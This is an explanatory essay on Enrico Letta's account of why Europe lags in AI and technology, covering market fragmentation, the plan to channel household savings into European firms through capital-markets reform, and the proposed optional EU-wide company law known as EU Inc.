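# Enrico Letta on European AI and technology: savings, company law and the growth of firms

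## Letta's account of why Europe lags in AI

Enrico Letta is an Italian politician and academic. He was prime minister from April 2013 to February 2014, led the centre-left Democratic Party from 2021 to 2023, and left parliament in December 2024 to become a dean at IE University in Madrid. Outside Italy he is probably best known for "Much more than a market", a report on the EU's single market that he presented in April 2024. He argues that Europe has fallen behind the United States largely because some of its most important markets are still divided along national borders. He has since applied that explanation to artificial intelligence with growing insistence, although AI was a minor topic in the report.

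On 30 June 2023 the European Council, where the heads of state and government of the EU countries meet, called for "an independent High-Level Report on the future of the Single Market" by March 2024 (quoted in ERA Portal Austria's *Much more than a Market*). The EU institutions then asked Letta to write it. In *Much more than a Market*, a condensed version of the report, Letta (2024) says he visited 65 European cities and held more than 400 meetings between September 2023 and April 2024. He met every national government, all the political groups in the European Parliament, trade unions, business associations and many ordinary citizens. The report arrived a month late, at a special summit on 17–18 April 2024 (European Sources Online). Letta intended it partly as material for the report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, was then writing.

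The single market is the EU's common economic area, in which goods, services, people and capital are meant to move freely (the "four freedoms"). Jacques Delors, then president of the European Commission (the EU's executive, which proposes its laws), presented the project in 1985, and it took effect in 1993. It relies on harmonisation, where countries adopt the same rules, and mutual recognition, where they keep their own rules but accept products that another member country has allowed onto its market.

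The EU can harmonise law through regulations or, more weakly, through directives. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member country in the same words. A directive sets an aim that each country must write into its own law, so a company selling across the whole EU may face 27 versions of it. Letta argues that, with so many members, mutual recognition and the gradual convergence of national laws have become too slow and complicated to give companies the benefits of a continental market.

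### From national markets to foreign technology

Letta's account begins with the creation of the single market, when governments deliberately left out finance, energy and electronic communications (telecoms) because they thought these sectors too strategic to run from beyond their own borders. He considers this a reasonable choice for its time. In 1985 the EU had fewer than half its present members, and China and India together made up less than 5% of the world economy. A national telecoms company or bank was then big enough. He argues that the world economy has since grown while these sectors have remained divided along national lines, so markets designed to protect domestic firms now hold them back.

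In telecoms, this keeps companies small. An operator that wants to serve several countries needs radio frequencies in each, and each government awards them on its own timetable and conditions. Operators could grow by merging instead, but Letta thinks competition authorities have also kept them small by concentrating on keeping the market open to new entrants. He wants authorities to treat Europe as the relevant market when they assess mergers, since a merger that looks large in one country can be small by world standards.

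Letta's favourite illustration is high-speed rail. European countries built their lines quickly and well, but all except the Paris–Brussels–Amsterdam route stop at the border. Even Brussels, Luxembourg and Strasbourg, which house the EU's institutions, have no high-speed line between them. Letta attributes this to mostly national tax incentives that disadvantage foreign operators.

Small firms have trouble developing costly technology because it needs funding before it earns anything. Finance therefore has two roles in Letta's argument, as one of the three divided sectors and as the source of funding for the others. In an interview for McKinsey's *Europe's next move*, he uses AI as the example, saying that private investment "is making all the difference" and that Europe is "too fragmented to mobilize" it. His remedy for this is a Savings and Investments Union, which would integrate Europe's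 financial markets so that household savings fund European investment.

Letta thinks that if Europe cannot finance its good research, others will use it. Europe has, in his words, a "vast but underutilised pool of data, expertise and startups", and unless Europeans exploit it themselves, the benefit may go to foreign companies better placed to do so. Founders and engineers can also leave. Letta observes that in Delors's day it was nearly inconceivable for European companies to move their operations outside the single market, whereas now many countries compete to attract them. Another of his proposals, an optional EU-wide company law known as the 28th regime, is meant to make it easier for them to stay.

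As a result, European companies now rely on outside technology for essential things. Letta considers this a security problem as well as a commercial one. Without large technology firms of its own, he writes, Europe will stay exposed to cyberattacks, disinformation and even military confrontation. He made the same point to the Centre for European Policy (cep), a German think tank. In cep's *Regulatory Simplification is the Best Way to Achieve European Integration*, he defines digital sovereignty as "Europe's ability to deploy its own 'Made in the EU' solutions", and expects it to come from a working digital market rather than from political declarations.

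Letta would add a fifth freedom to the single market's existing four, covering research, innovation, data, knowledge and education. He traces the idea to Delors, who hinted near the end of his term that the single market needed a new dimension. Letta wants researchers and their results to cross borders more easily, but he also wants research and innovation to be at the centre of the single market, and asks the Commission to draw up an action plan to bring that about. *Enrico Letta's report* (2024), from the Centre for European Reform (CER), a London think tank, calls the use of the word "freedom" here "a mostly rhetorical flourish", but agrees that Letta has found Europe's most urgent problem. The criticism of the word seems fair, because citizens and companies can go to court to enforce the existing four freedoms, and an action plan gives them nothing comparable.

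In 2024, Letta credited EU digital law with preventing a separate rulebook in every country. He did not blame it for Europe's weakness in technology, though that is a popular explanation, and said only that rules alone would not produce innovation. CER found this an "unexpected judgement", given how many companies complain that the same laws are complex and uncertain.

Some steps of Letta's argument are stronger than others when applied to AI. Finance matters directly, because training a large AI model is expensive and the firm must raise the money. Energy matters somewhat too. Letta puts industrial electricity prices in the EU at close to twice the American level, and although his concern is manufacturing, data centres also buy electricity. Telecoms seem to matter less, because a company selling access to an AI model doesn't need a radio licence to do business in Portugal. Such a company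 is more likely to be held back by barriers to selling services across borders, which Letta also mentions but gives less prominence than the three sectors.

### What the figures measure

The European and American economies were of comparable size in 1993. From then until 2022, Letta reports, GDP per head (yearly output divided by population) grew by almost 60% in the United States and by less than 30% in Europe. Those figures correspond to annual growth of roughly 1.6% and 0.9%. Over 29 years, that difference raises the ratio of American to European GDP per head by nearly a quarter.

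This divergence is real and large, but we cannot learn much about AI from it, because the series stops in 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in the last weeks of that year. The divergence also does not show that fragmentation was the cause. Europe became more integrated over those three decades, as Letta himself says, so an opponent could ask why the gap widened while fragmentation was decreasing. Letta would presumably reply with his argument about the smaller world, that the importance of size grew faster than Europe integrated. That may well be right, but the growth figures are equally compatible with other explanations, and choosing between them would require evidence about particular industries.

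Letta's telecoms figures come closer to showing the mechanism behind Europe's lag. He gives the average number of subscribers per operator alongside a measure of how much each region invests in its networks.

| | Subscribers per operator | Telecoms investment per head in 2021, adjusted for GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 5 million | €104 |
| United States | 107 million | €150 |
| China | 467 million | €110 |
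| Japan | not given | €260 |

The first column leaves little doubt that the European telecoms market is fragmented. The average American operator has about 21 times as many customers as the average European one, and the average Chinese operator has more than 90 times as many.

The second column supports Letta less than he suggests. If size produced investment, China should be far ahead, but it invests barely more per head than Europe. The United States fits the theory better, and Japan leads by a wide margin. The table covers only four regions and does not control for geography, prices or the age of the networks, so it cannot settle whether larger operators invest more. Letta also concedes that European customers have benefited from the crowded market, for instance through lower prices, so consolidation would have a drawback.

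The telecoms figures bear on AI only by analogy. They show how small companies stayed in a technology-heavy industry that Europe left divided into national markets, but they do not count AI models, researchers, computing power or the money going into AI companies. The analogy is suggestive, but AI companies did not start out under national licences, and the figures would not persuade someone who doubts that fragmentation is their main problem.

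### AI in the report and in Letta's later statements

Very little of the full report is about AI. Letta accepts there that the strongest models were built outside Europe, but argues that Europe can still lead in applications, the products and services that companies build on top of a model. Otherwise, the report mostly mentions AI alongside other technologies. *Research, innovation and data*, an analysis of the fifth freedom by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, lists AI among the areas in which Letta wants a strong European technological base, along with data use, quantum computing, biotechnology, bio-robotics and space. In the condensed version, he explains the fifth freedom without mentioning AI.

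The hope about applications is in some tension with the rest of the diagnosis. If a hospital in Lyon buys a diagnostic tool from a firm in Munich, and the tool runs on an American model, both the hospital and the firm depend on the American supplier. Success in applications would bring Europe valuable income and jobs, but on its own it would deepen the reliance on outside technology that Letta warns about.

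Letta put the matter more bluntly in a speech at a conference in Bormio on 6 June 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, an Italian agency report. He said the Americans had won on artificial intelligence because they put a lot of money into it, while every European country wants to launch its own domestic plan with sums that are "peanuts" by comparison. Three days later, in Euronews' *Letta* (2026), he said Europeans did not want to be "a colony" of either the United States or China.

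This shift from divided markets to lack of money is mostly a change of emphasis. In 2024 Letta already wrote that Europe needed speed, scale and "above all" sufficient financial resources, although the large costs he had in mind then were for the green and digital transition, the admission of new members and defence. He also still blames fragmentation. In Dublin on 16 February 2026, he called it "the main reason for our weakness", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *'Failure to compete' leaves EU vulnerable* (2026). *The EU 'must be obsessed' with completing market integration* (Puggioni, 2026) describes the slide behind him when he addressed EU leaders at a Belgian castle that same month. Its three columns covered finance, energy and connectivity, the same sectors as in 2024. In July, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) in Singapore, he called the US "the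 superpower of finance" and attributed this to the fragmentation of everyone else.

In Letta's account, Europe spends too little on AI because it is divided, so at Bormio he called for a more united market. He asked the EU institutions to move quickly on "One Europe, One Market", a roadmap that grew out of his work. Informat.ro's *Enrico Letta says that the single market has become the test* summarises a paper in which he describes the roadmap. Parliament, the Council and the Commission adopted it in April 2026 and committed themselves to decisive progress by the end of 2027. One of its five blocks covers digital transformation and AI, which gives AI more prominence than before.

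It has become less clear whose money he means. The national plans he mocked at Bormio seem to be government programmes, which governments could fix by pooling them. Elsewhere he says that public money will not be enough. In UBS's *Reimagining single market part two*, a 2025 interview, he praises the Juncker plan, an EU investment programme that ran from 2015 to 2020, and then says that Europe must now win "by mobilizing private capital". Governments could combine their AI budgets next year without changing any rules on pensions or stock exchanges, but attracting private investors on the American scale would need years of financial reform, and those investors would still have to find European AI companies they wanted to buy.

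At Bormio, Letta also cited how people respond to failure as a cause, separate from money and borders. He said Americans get over their failures because they try again and win. If he is right, part of the gap lies in how European lenders, investors and families treat someone whose first company failed, and it is hard to see how a larger market would change that.

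## Moving household savings into European technology firms

Europeans save a great deal, but European technology firms have trouble raising large sums. Letta puts private savings in the EU at €33 trillion, "predominantly held in currency and deposits". He writes that around €300 billion of families' savings goes abroad every year, chiefly to the United States, because European financial markets are fragmented. In *Unlocking Europe's strategic future* (2025), he writes that "Europe is not short of capital. It is short of capital mobilisation." The Savings and Investments Union is his attempt to connect European savings with the technology firms that need funding.

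"Predominantly" is too strong, because only about a third of the money is in the bank. The rest is already in shares, funds, insurance policies and other assets. Basar (2024), in *EU Needs to Unlock €33 Trillion in Private Savings*, quotes a passage of the full report that gives the share in current accounts as 34.1%. Banque de France (2024) gives 32% for cash and deposits together, against 12% in the United States, and the Council of the EU counts about €10 trillion of deposits. But if Europeans also kept only 12% in cash and deposits, about €6.6 trillion would move elsewhere. New Financial, a think tank working with the fund manager Fidelity, made a lower estimate of €4.8 trillion, according to Mitra (2025), in *EU savers missing €4.8tn investment opportunity, report warns*.

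The €300 billion is harder to judge. It is about 0.9% of the €33 trillion, but that compares one year's flow with wealth that families built up over decades. Draghi's report puts what EU households saved in 2022 at €1.39 trillion, so the outflow would be about a fifth of one year's new savings.

Letta gives no source for the €300 billion figure in his condensed report and does not say whether it is gross or net. The passage that Basar quotes from the full report mentions the outflow without a number, and by 2025 Letta was writing of "hundreds of billions". If Europeans buy €10 billion of American shares while Americans buy €7 billion of European ones, the gross outflow is €10 billion and the net outflow is €3 billion. Letta writes of families' savings going abroad, which suggests a gross flow, but the figure is probably net, given its size. Bruegel's *EU savers need a single-market place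 to invest* (2024) puts household savings at more than twice the EU's GDP, which makes €300 billion a little under 2% of GDP, about what one would expect of the EU's surplus with the rest of the world.

### From a bank deposit to an AI company

Letta divides the plan into the supply of capital, the demand for it, and the market structure and supervision in between. He wants governments to reform all three together, because more savings will not help if no company can take the investment or if the money cannot cross borders.

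Suppose a nurse in Seville has savings in a bank account, and an AI company in Berlin is raising a late funding round, in which professional investors provide a large sum before the company lists on a stock exchange. The bank lends those savings out, but it wants regular repayments and collateral, and a company that is spending heavily on computing power may have little of either to offer. The company needs equity from investors who will risk losing everything in exchange for a share of the gains.

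For household savings to reach European technology firms, savers would first have to move their money, and most people never get round to it. Letta therefore proposes an EU-wide long-term savings product that would enrol workers automatically unless they opted out. CER complains that he barely explains how this would fit with existing national pensions or improve companies' access to capital.

Household savings then need to be managed by funds big enough to take risks. A fund with €100 billion can invest €200 million in young companies and survive losing it all, while a small fund may not think it worth hiring anyone to look for such companies. Basar reports Letta as arguing that European pension funds are small because welfare and pension systems are national. Insurers in the euro area hold much more money than pension funds do. Letta would free some of it by making national practices more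 alike in how large insurers calculate the capital they must keep in reserve.

Pension managers also want safe assets, so Letta proposes a common European debt instrument. The Commission, the European Investment Bank (the EU's public lender) and the European Stability Mechanism (the euro area's rescue fund) already issue bonds. He wants them to do so under one framework, so that investors treat the bonds as one product and use it as a reference for pricing riskier assets. The Berlin company would benefit indirectly at best. CER likes the idea of a safe asset but doubts that this version would be large enough, because in 2024 the EU had issued about €500 billion of debt, not counting the other two bodies, while France alone had issued more than €3 trillion.

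Money invested across a border within the EU faces different rules on withholding tax, shareholders' rights and insolvency. The EU also has 27 stock exchanges, 18 clearing markets and 21 settlement markets, whereas the United States has one company for clearing and one for settlement. Clearing and settlement are the steps that complete a trade once buyer and seller have agreed. Two reports by the Giovannini group described many of these barriers in 2001 and 2003. Letta wants more harmonised rules and a stronger European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets watchdog, so that large cross-border firms would answer to one supervisor.

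Late-round investors also need a way to sell their shares later, and they are less willing to invest if they expect a low price. According to Crowdfund Insider's *EU single market report calls for a clear strategy to bolster private* (2024), new shares in the EU often sell at valuations up to 40% below American ones. Letta proposes a stock exchange for deep tech, meaning firms built on new science, such as AI and quantum computing. It would have its own rules and supervision, and would serve pension funds and large asset managers that can wait years for a return. The proposal is slightly at odds with his complaint that Europe has too many exchanges, although he also favours merging the existing ones.

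None of these measures obliges the nurse's fund to invest in Berlin. It could buy Nasdaq shares instead, and its duty to the nurse may require this if they offer a better return. When American fund managers asked Letta in April 2024 whether he wanted Europeans to favour European investments, he replied that linking savings to "some missions" would need fiscal incentives. Taxes are largely a national matter, so those incentives would depend on 27 finance ministries.

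### Why the Capital Markets Union stalled

The EU had been trying to integrate its financial markets since 2015, under the name Capital Markets Union. Letta thinks it failed partly because people saw it as "an end in itself". Few voters care where shares are settled, but the banks, exchanges and regulators that stand to lose from integration care a great deal. He concludes that pressure to integrate must come from people outside finance who want something that only integrated markets can fund. In 2024 his main example was the green and digital transition, and a year later he added innovation, infrastructure and defence.

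Governments quarrel over how to share the public cost of these projects, and Letta thinks they will find it very hard to agree unless private money covers part of the bill first.

CER thinks the report's section on capital markets gives governments better political reasons to act than the rest of the report does, and Letta's argument explains why a defence or climate minister might support a technical project. But those who would lose from the reform may still oppose it, even if they share its purpose. A regulator in Luxembourg, for example, may want European AI companies to thrive and still prefer to keep its own powers.

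### The trade surplus

CER's most serious objection is that Europe would have to consume more, not save more, to reverse the €300 billion flow of savings to America. Europe saves more than it spends and runs a large trade surplus, while the United States consumes more than it produces and runs a deficit. CER calls the flow "a natural consequence" of this.

The objection rests on an accounting identity:

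S − I = CA

S is what a country's households, companies and governments save, and I is what they invest at home in assets such as buildings, machines and software. CA is the current account balance, mostly exports minus imports, plus net income from abroad. Leaving aside some small items, a country that saves more than it invests at home must put the difference into foreign assets.

If the nurse moves €1,000 from a deposit into existing shares of a European company, the seller of those shares receives the €1,000. Saving and investment don't change, so neither does the net outflow. If automatic enrolment makes people save more than before, the outflow grows unless investment rises too. CER is therefore right about the total, and a plan that only rearranged household portfolios would not bring the €300 billion back to Europe.

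CER is too quick, however, to treat higher consumption as the only way to reduce the outflow, because higher investment in Europe would also reduce it. Suppose the Berlin company sells new shares and spends the proceeds on American chips for a data centre. Investment and imports rise, and the surplus falls by the same amount. The identity also doesn't establish causation. Europe's surplus may push savings to America, or high American returns may attract the savings and push up the dollar, which widens the American trade deficit. Letta's argument depends on something like the second explanation, in which better opportunities in Europe would keep the savings there.

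He also hopes to attract more money from abroad. If that means a net inflow, Europe would have to run a current account deficit, which governments proud of their exports may not welcome.

The objection is much weaker against Letta's complaint about deposits. The identity fixes how much capital a country sends abroad on balance, but not whether its households hold deposits or shares. The Netherlands, for example, has both very large pension funds and a large surplus. A country could keep its surplus and still provide more risk capital to its own companies, as long as foreigners bought more of its safer assets or its own investors bought fewer foreign shares.

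### Would the money reach late funding rounds?

More share ownership would not automatically mean more money for AI companies. Ordinary funds mostly buy existing shares in large listed firms, and only purchases of new shares or stakes in venture funds put cash into a young company. Tran, in *The Enrico Letta Report and the state of the EU's Capital Market*, argues that other steps would do more for growth than persuading households to move money out of deposits, and that much of the work is the "unglamorous and painstaking" harmonisation of rules. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) agrees with Letta that Europe has enough savings and calls the problem one of "allocation and scale". It adds that supervision and market infrastructure matter but are rarely the main constraint.

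The French AI company Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, of which €1.3 billion came from ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines. The other investors included American venture firms and Bpifrance, a French state-owned investment bank. Most of the money was European, but it came from an industrial company rather than from pension savings. This is a single example, so it does not establish who usually finances large funding rounds, and few AI companies can count on a partner like ASML.

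When American investors fund European companies, some of the capital may originally be European. A European pension fund can invest in a Californian venture fund that then backs a company in Berlin, in which case the Californian fund gets the fees and much of the influence. That would be a reason to want larger European funds even if the net outflow never changed.

### Supervision

In March 2025, the European Commission's *A Strategy to Foster Citizens' Wealth and Economic Competitiveness in the EU* adopted Letta's name for the project. The Commission followed it on 4 December 2025 with the market integration and supervision package, the most important bill so far. According to the Council of the EU, the package would have put all crypto-asset service providers, as well as significant trading venues, clearing houses and securities depositories, under ESMA's direct supervision.

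Countries with a large financial industry had long resisted such integration. In 2024 CER named Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, and suspected that they feared losing revenue from their aggressive tax rates. It thought they would gain from integration, because finance tends to gather where it is already strong. Some of them have since changed their position. In July 2026 the Dutch minister, Eelco Heinen, called for "a strong ESMA" with direct supervision of many large cross-border firms, according to Agence Europe, although Eunews (2026) reported that the Netherlands and Belgium also wanted no "unnecessary duplication" of supervisors. Luxembourg was warier. Tageblatt's *Risiko scheint einstweilen gebannt* (2026) described the Commission's plans as a risk to the country's financial centre that a compromise paper seemed to have averted for the time being.

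On 9 October 2026, finance ministers agreed on the key elements of their position, with Luxembourg's support. According to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026), ESMA would take over supervision of the most significant cross-border trading venues and the major clearing houses and depositories, but at first only the most significant cross-border crypto firms. It would get a full-time executive board with a chair and five independent members. National authorities would keep a separate board, which would be in charge of regulatory decisions, strategy and the budget.

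Simon Harris, the Irish finance minister, called the deal the "biggest move in decades" (The Irish Times, *EU governments agree on long-stalled capital markets reform*, 2026). The deal is less than the Commission wanted but fairly close to Letta's recommendation of an EU authority for matters of European size and national authorities for the rest. It is not yet law, and talks between the Council and the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament has its own position. At the end of October, Parliament was the last chance for those who want ESMA to take a more nuanced approach, according to Thiruchelvam's *Competitiveness mandate for Esma faces uphill battle* (2026).

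### Savers and pensions

The measures aimed at households have fared worse. In December 2025 negotiators for Parliament and the member countries agreed on new rules to inform and protect small investors, and Parliament's approval was expected to be a formality. On 12 November 2026 Parliament rejected them by 300 votes to 286. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte* reports objections from left and right. René Repasi, a German Social Democrat, said the rules would have overloaded consumers with information, and regretted that they did not ban the commissions that banks and insurers pay to people who sell their products. The conservative Markus Ferber objected to another layer of regulation and told the Commission to start again. The Council has yet to vote, and the two sides could renegotiate the text.

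The Commission's non-binding recommendation on pensions encourages governments to adopt automatic enrolment and tools that let people track their pension rights, but the schemes would remain national. Results may vary, since SUERF (2026), a European network of economists and central bankers, describes the record of tax incentives, automatic enrolment and retirement education as mixed. The March 2025 strategy also promised a European blueprint for savings and investment accounts. British experience with similar accounts suggests that governments have to promote them hard. ECMI's *Mobilising retail savings for deeper capital markets* finds that account openings in Britain rose fastest between 1987 and 1999, when ministers were campaigning for share ownership.

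No EU-wide product of the kind Letta proposed exists yet, and in June 2026 the Jacques Delors Centre (2026) was still urging policymakers to create one. The package that ministers agreed in October also does not include the deep tech exchange or the common debt instrument.

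## One optional company law for the whole EU

An investor who buys shares in a foreign start-up has to deal with a foreign legal system. A Dutch fund that wants part of a Portuguese company must find out how Portugal treats new shares, voting rights and bankruptcy, and little of that will help when it looks at a Finnish company. Letta proposes a 28th regime, a set of EU rules that companies could choose alongside the 27 national systems. His report recommends a broad version, the European Code of Business Law. The Commission proposed a much narrower one, EU Inc., on 18 March 2026, and it was still not law in early December.

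### Letta's code and its forerunners

Letta's code centres on a "simplified European company", a legal form open to firms anywhere in the EU. *The 28th regime corporate legal framework*, a briefing by Hallak for the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), lists other areas the code might cover, including banking, securities, intellectual property, insolvency, employment and tax law. The code would replace national law where only the EU has the power to legislate. Elsewhere, firms could choose whether to use it. Letta expects it to help small and medium-sized companies most, presumably because they are the least able to pay for lawyers in several countries.

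The idea is older than Letta's report. According to *Un Code européen des affaires pour un marché unique simplifié* (2024), a notice from the day he presented the report, he took up a project begun by the Association Henri Capitant, a French association of jurists. Gide, a French law firm, describes a draft that went well beyond company law, with European loans, guarantees, bonds and insurance, and a tax regime for innovative start-ups.

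EPRS (2025) notes that Letta cites two models, the Uniform Commercial Code in the United States and OHADA, an organisation that harmonises business law in Africa. Neither is optional for companies, because American states enact the Uniform Commercial Code as their own law and OHADA's acts override the national laws of its members. Each American state has its own company law, and start-ups looking for venture capital mostly register in Delaware because investors know its law and trust its courts. This suggests investors can accept many company laws as long as one is familiar, which is a better argument for an optional regime than either of Letta's models.

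The EU already has one optional company form, the European Company, which governments agreed on in 2001 and firms have been able to use since 2004. It requires €120,000 in capital, and only existing companies can create one, for instance by merging or converting. The Commission tried again in 2008 with a European private company meant for smaller firms. Every government had to consent, and they could not agree on employee participation, the right of workers in some countries to seats or a say on company boards. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2014. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *The drafting of a European Business Code* says that other attempts to align business law attracted few users because they did not meet businesses' needs.

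### What the Commission kept

The regime proposed in the European Commission's *The 28th Regime Corporate Legal Framework* (2026) would be open to companies of any size in any line of business. It would cover much less law than Letta's code could.

| Area of law | European Code of Business Law | EU Inc. |
|---|---|---|
| Company law | A simplified European company | A common company form, with online registration in 48 hours for at most €100 and no minimum capital |
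| Employee stock options | Could fall under the code's employment and tax rules | An optional common scheme, with tax due only when the employee sells the shares |
| Insolvency | Possible part of the code | Simplified winding-up for innovative start-ups only |
| Employment | Possible part of the code | Existing national and EU law |
| Company taxation | Possible part of the code | National law |
| Anything the EU rules leave out | National law | The law of the country of registration |

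The 48-hour and €100 limits apply only to founders who use the Commission's standard articles of association, the document that sets out how a company is run. To count as an innovative start-up under the winding-up rules, a company must be less than ten years old, have fewer than 100 employees, and keep either its turnover or its balance sheet below €10 million.

The legal basis of the proposal explains much of the difference. The Commission relies on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lets Parliament and a qualified majority of governments harmonise national laws for the single market. No single government can therefore veto EU Inc., whereas any one of them could veto the European private company. But Article 114 does not cover tax or the rights of employees, so a code that included company taxation would need the agreement of all 27 governments. The Commission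 argues that its rule on taxing stock options is only a means to the proposal's main aim. A government that disliked the rule might challenge that argument at the Court of Justice.

Laws based on Article 114 must also bring national laws closer together, and a purely European company form that left them unchanged would not do so. EU Inc. is therefore a national company form that every country would have to offer, with the same core rules. On matters those rules don't cover, an Estonian EU Inc. would follow Estonian law and a German one would follow German law.

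### An AI start-up in three countries

Suppose two founders start an AI company in Tallinn, hire engineers in Munich and raise €5 million from a fund in Paris.

As an EU Inc., the company would get its tax and VAT numbers as part of registration. Estonia already registers companies quickly online, so the founders would gain less than founders in a country that requires a notary.

The authorities in Munich could not require the company to set up a German subsidiary before granting it a licence or public support. German employment law would still govern the engineers' contracts, and the company would still have to deal with German payroll tax and social security. The European Commission promises in *Towards a 28th regime for EU companies* (2026) to look into whether people who telework full-time across borders could be covered by the social security law of their employer's country, but that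 would be a separate measure.

The engineers would benefit most from the stock option scheme. Suppose one of them pays €1,000 for shares worth €41,000 on the day she receives them. She can't easily sell them because the company isn't listed, yet some countries would tax her immediately on the €40,000 difference. Under the common scheme, she would owe nothing until she sold. If she sold for €61,000, every country would calculate the same gain of €60,000, but each would still set its own rate. She would pay €15,000 at 25% and €27,000 at 45%.

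The Paris fund could read the company's articles in a language customary in international business, in practice English, and buy its shares online without a notary. It could also use a SAFE, an agreement popular with American investors, in which the investor pays now and receives shares later, usually at the next funding round. But a dispute with the founders over how to run the company would probably go to an Estonian court. Estonia would also decide whether an EU Inc. could list on a main stock exchange, though it would have to allow listings on smaller growth markets.

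If the company failed while it was still small, a court would normally have six months to wind it up. Once it had 100 employees, ordinary Estonian insolvency law would apply instead. Differences between countries' insolvency laws should narrow too, because in March 2026 the EU gave final approval to a separate law harmonising parts of them, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council greenlights common EU rules for insolvency proceedings* (2026).

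Letta's code could in principle settle far more of this. The company might use one set of employment rules in Tallinn and Munich, pay tax under one regime and go through the same insolvency procedure at any size. But governments would first have to agree on which employment rules and taxes to include, whereas EU Inc. has more than 100 articles that a lawyer can apply to the Tallinn company. Neither version would make the Paris fund any larger or end the shortage of late-stage capital.

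### The 110% tariff

Supporters of a stronger single market often cite an estimate by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). As Hallak reports it, barriers inside the EU are equivalent to a tariff of about 44% on goods and 110% on services. Nobody actually pays these tariffs. Economists generally infer such figures by comparing how much countries trade with each other and how much they trade at home. In a simplified form, the calculation is:

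1 + t = R^(1/ε)

R is the ratio of domestic to cross-border trade, adjusted for the size of the economies. The exponent depends on ε, which measures how strongly buyers respond to prices, and t is the tariff that would explain the gap between domestic and cross-border trade. If R is 20, t is about 111% when ε is 4 and about 45% when ε is 8. The result therefore depends heavily on how strongly buyers are assumed to respond to prices.

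R also reflects everything else that keeps trade within national borders. A Polish law firm sells little in Spain because its lawyers know Polish law and speak Polish, and most people want a dentist nearby. Professional licences, consumer rules and taxes also limit trade between countries. Company law is only one of these barriers, and it affects who owns and finances a firm more than where the firm can sell. The Tallinn company can already sell its software in Spain as an ordinary Estonian company. Several participants in the Commission's consultations also said that many of the difficulties lay outside company law.

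The Commission's estimates of the savings are modest. It expects about 308,000 companies to use EU Inc. over ten years and to save between €328 million and €440 million in administrative costs, or roughly €1,100 to €1,400 each. On a share sale worth €500,000, investors would save between €1,780 and €2,850, or about half a percent. These figures leave out the possible benefit that matters most to Letta, which is that some companies would stay and grow in Europe instead of moving to America.

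Faster registration seems unlikely to achieve this by itself. According to the Commission, the EU creates more technology start-ups backed by venture capital than any other region, but had only 331 unicorns (private companies worth over $1 billion) in 2025, against 1,963 in the United States. If EU Inc. makes a difference to AI firms, it will more likely be through its rules on shares, stock options and funding rounds than through 48-hour registration.

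### Start-ups, employers, unions and governments

Start-up groups want one register and one court. Allied for Startups, a lobby group whose views Hallak summarises, welcomes the proposal but complains that registration would still run through national registers with different procedures. It would have liked a specialised chamber attached to the EU's Court of Justice, whereas the Commission only suggests that each country consider a specialised court of its own. The case for an EU chamber is good, because if 27 national courts interpret the same article, an investor can't be sure that an Estonian judge will read it as a French one would. National courts can refer questions to the Court of Justice, but an answer often takes more than a year, which may be too long for a start-up.

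BusinessEurope, the main employers' federation, supports EU Inc. but would rather have a narrow law soon, with labour, tax and insolvency law left out. This is reasonable, because disagreement over workers' rights blocked the proposal for a European private company, even though most of that proposal was about something else. *Reinventing Europe's Single Market*, a paper from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, instead proposes extending Letta's regime to tax and labour markets, where ECIPE sees more to gain. ECIPE is probably right about the gain, but such a regime would be far harder to pass.

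Trade unions fear that companies will register wherever workers' rights are weakest. Under the proposal, the law of the country of registration governs employee participation, and founders may register in one country and do most of their business in another. A German company with more than 500 employees generally has to give its employees a third of the seats on its supervisory board. Estonian law has no equivalent for private companies, so if the Tallinn start-up grew to 600 employees in Munich, they would have no right to seats. The European Trade Union Institute, a research body linked to the unions, considers the 28th regime unnecessary and potentially harmful. In June 2026 the European Trade Union Confederation called on the Commission to withdraw the proposal, Agence Europe reported.

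The Commission replies, correctly, that EU Inc. would follow the same worker participation rules as comparable national companies. An ordinary Estonian company can already employ 600 people in Munich without giving them board seats. If an existing German company moved to Estonia, EU law could require it to negotiate with its employees first. But that requirement protects only rights workers already have, so it would not give board seats to the German employees of a company founded in Tallinn. EU Inc. would make this existing loophole cheaper to use and better known. Basing participation on where people work would close it, but employers would object, and investors could no longer tell a company's board rules from where it is registered.

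Governments worry that a company people can set up online within 48 hours, with no capital, would suit money launderers as well as honest founders. Since all 27 countries would have to recognise it, careless checks in one would affect the others. The proposal therefore keeps a legal check before registration, but it must be done within the 48 hours. A few governments also wanted a meaningful minimum capital, which seems a weaker demand because a company can spend its capital soon after registering. The Commission would instead require directors to test whether the company can pay its debts before it pays a dividend, and hold them personally liable if they don't.

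### From Parliament's resolution to the Council's mandate

On 20 January 2026 Parliament backed a 28th regime by 492 votes to 144, with 28 abstentions. Its resolution differed from what the Commission proposed two months later. Parliament wanted a directive, a form limited to unlisted companies with at least €1 of capital, and strong protection for employee participation. The Commission chose a regulation, partly to prevent countries from adding their own rules.

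The day after the Commission published its proposal, EU leaders launched the "One Europe, One Market" agenda, with the 28th regime as its first priority. The *Aide Memoire for March 2026 European Council Conclusions* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for EU Inc. and tells lawmakers to favour regulations over directives.

The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its negotiating mandate on 23 October (Council of the EU, *EU Inc*, 2026). The mandate drops the central register that the Commission had planned to develop from the shared online entry point, and the law would apply 21 months after entering into force instead of 12. Bonini (2026), in *28esimo regime, il Consiglio dà più prerogative e più tempo agli Stati*, says the mandate gives member countries more powers and more time.

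Campaigners for EU Inc. say that this guts the plan. They have a point about the register, which was the closest thing in the proposal to the single European institution that start-ups had asked for. Without it, the quality of an EU Inc. registration will depend even more on the country that handles it. But the campaigners overstate the loss if the rest of the proposal survives, because a company doesn't need a central register to use SAFEs, sell shares online or do without minimum capital.

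Letta's call for quick action on "One Europe, One Market" implies support for passing EU Inc., but EU Inc. is narrower than the code he recommended. Even the Commission's original version would leave most of the employment, tax and insolvency law he had in mind at the national level.

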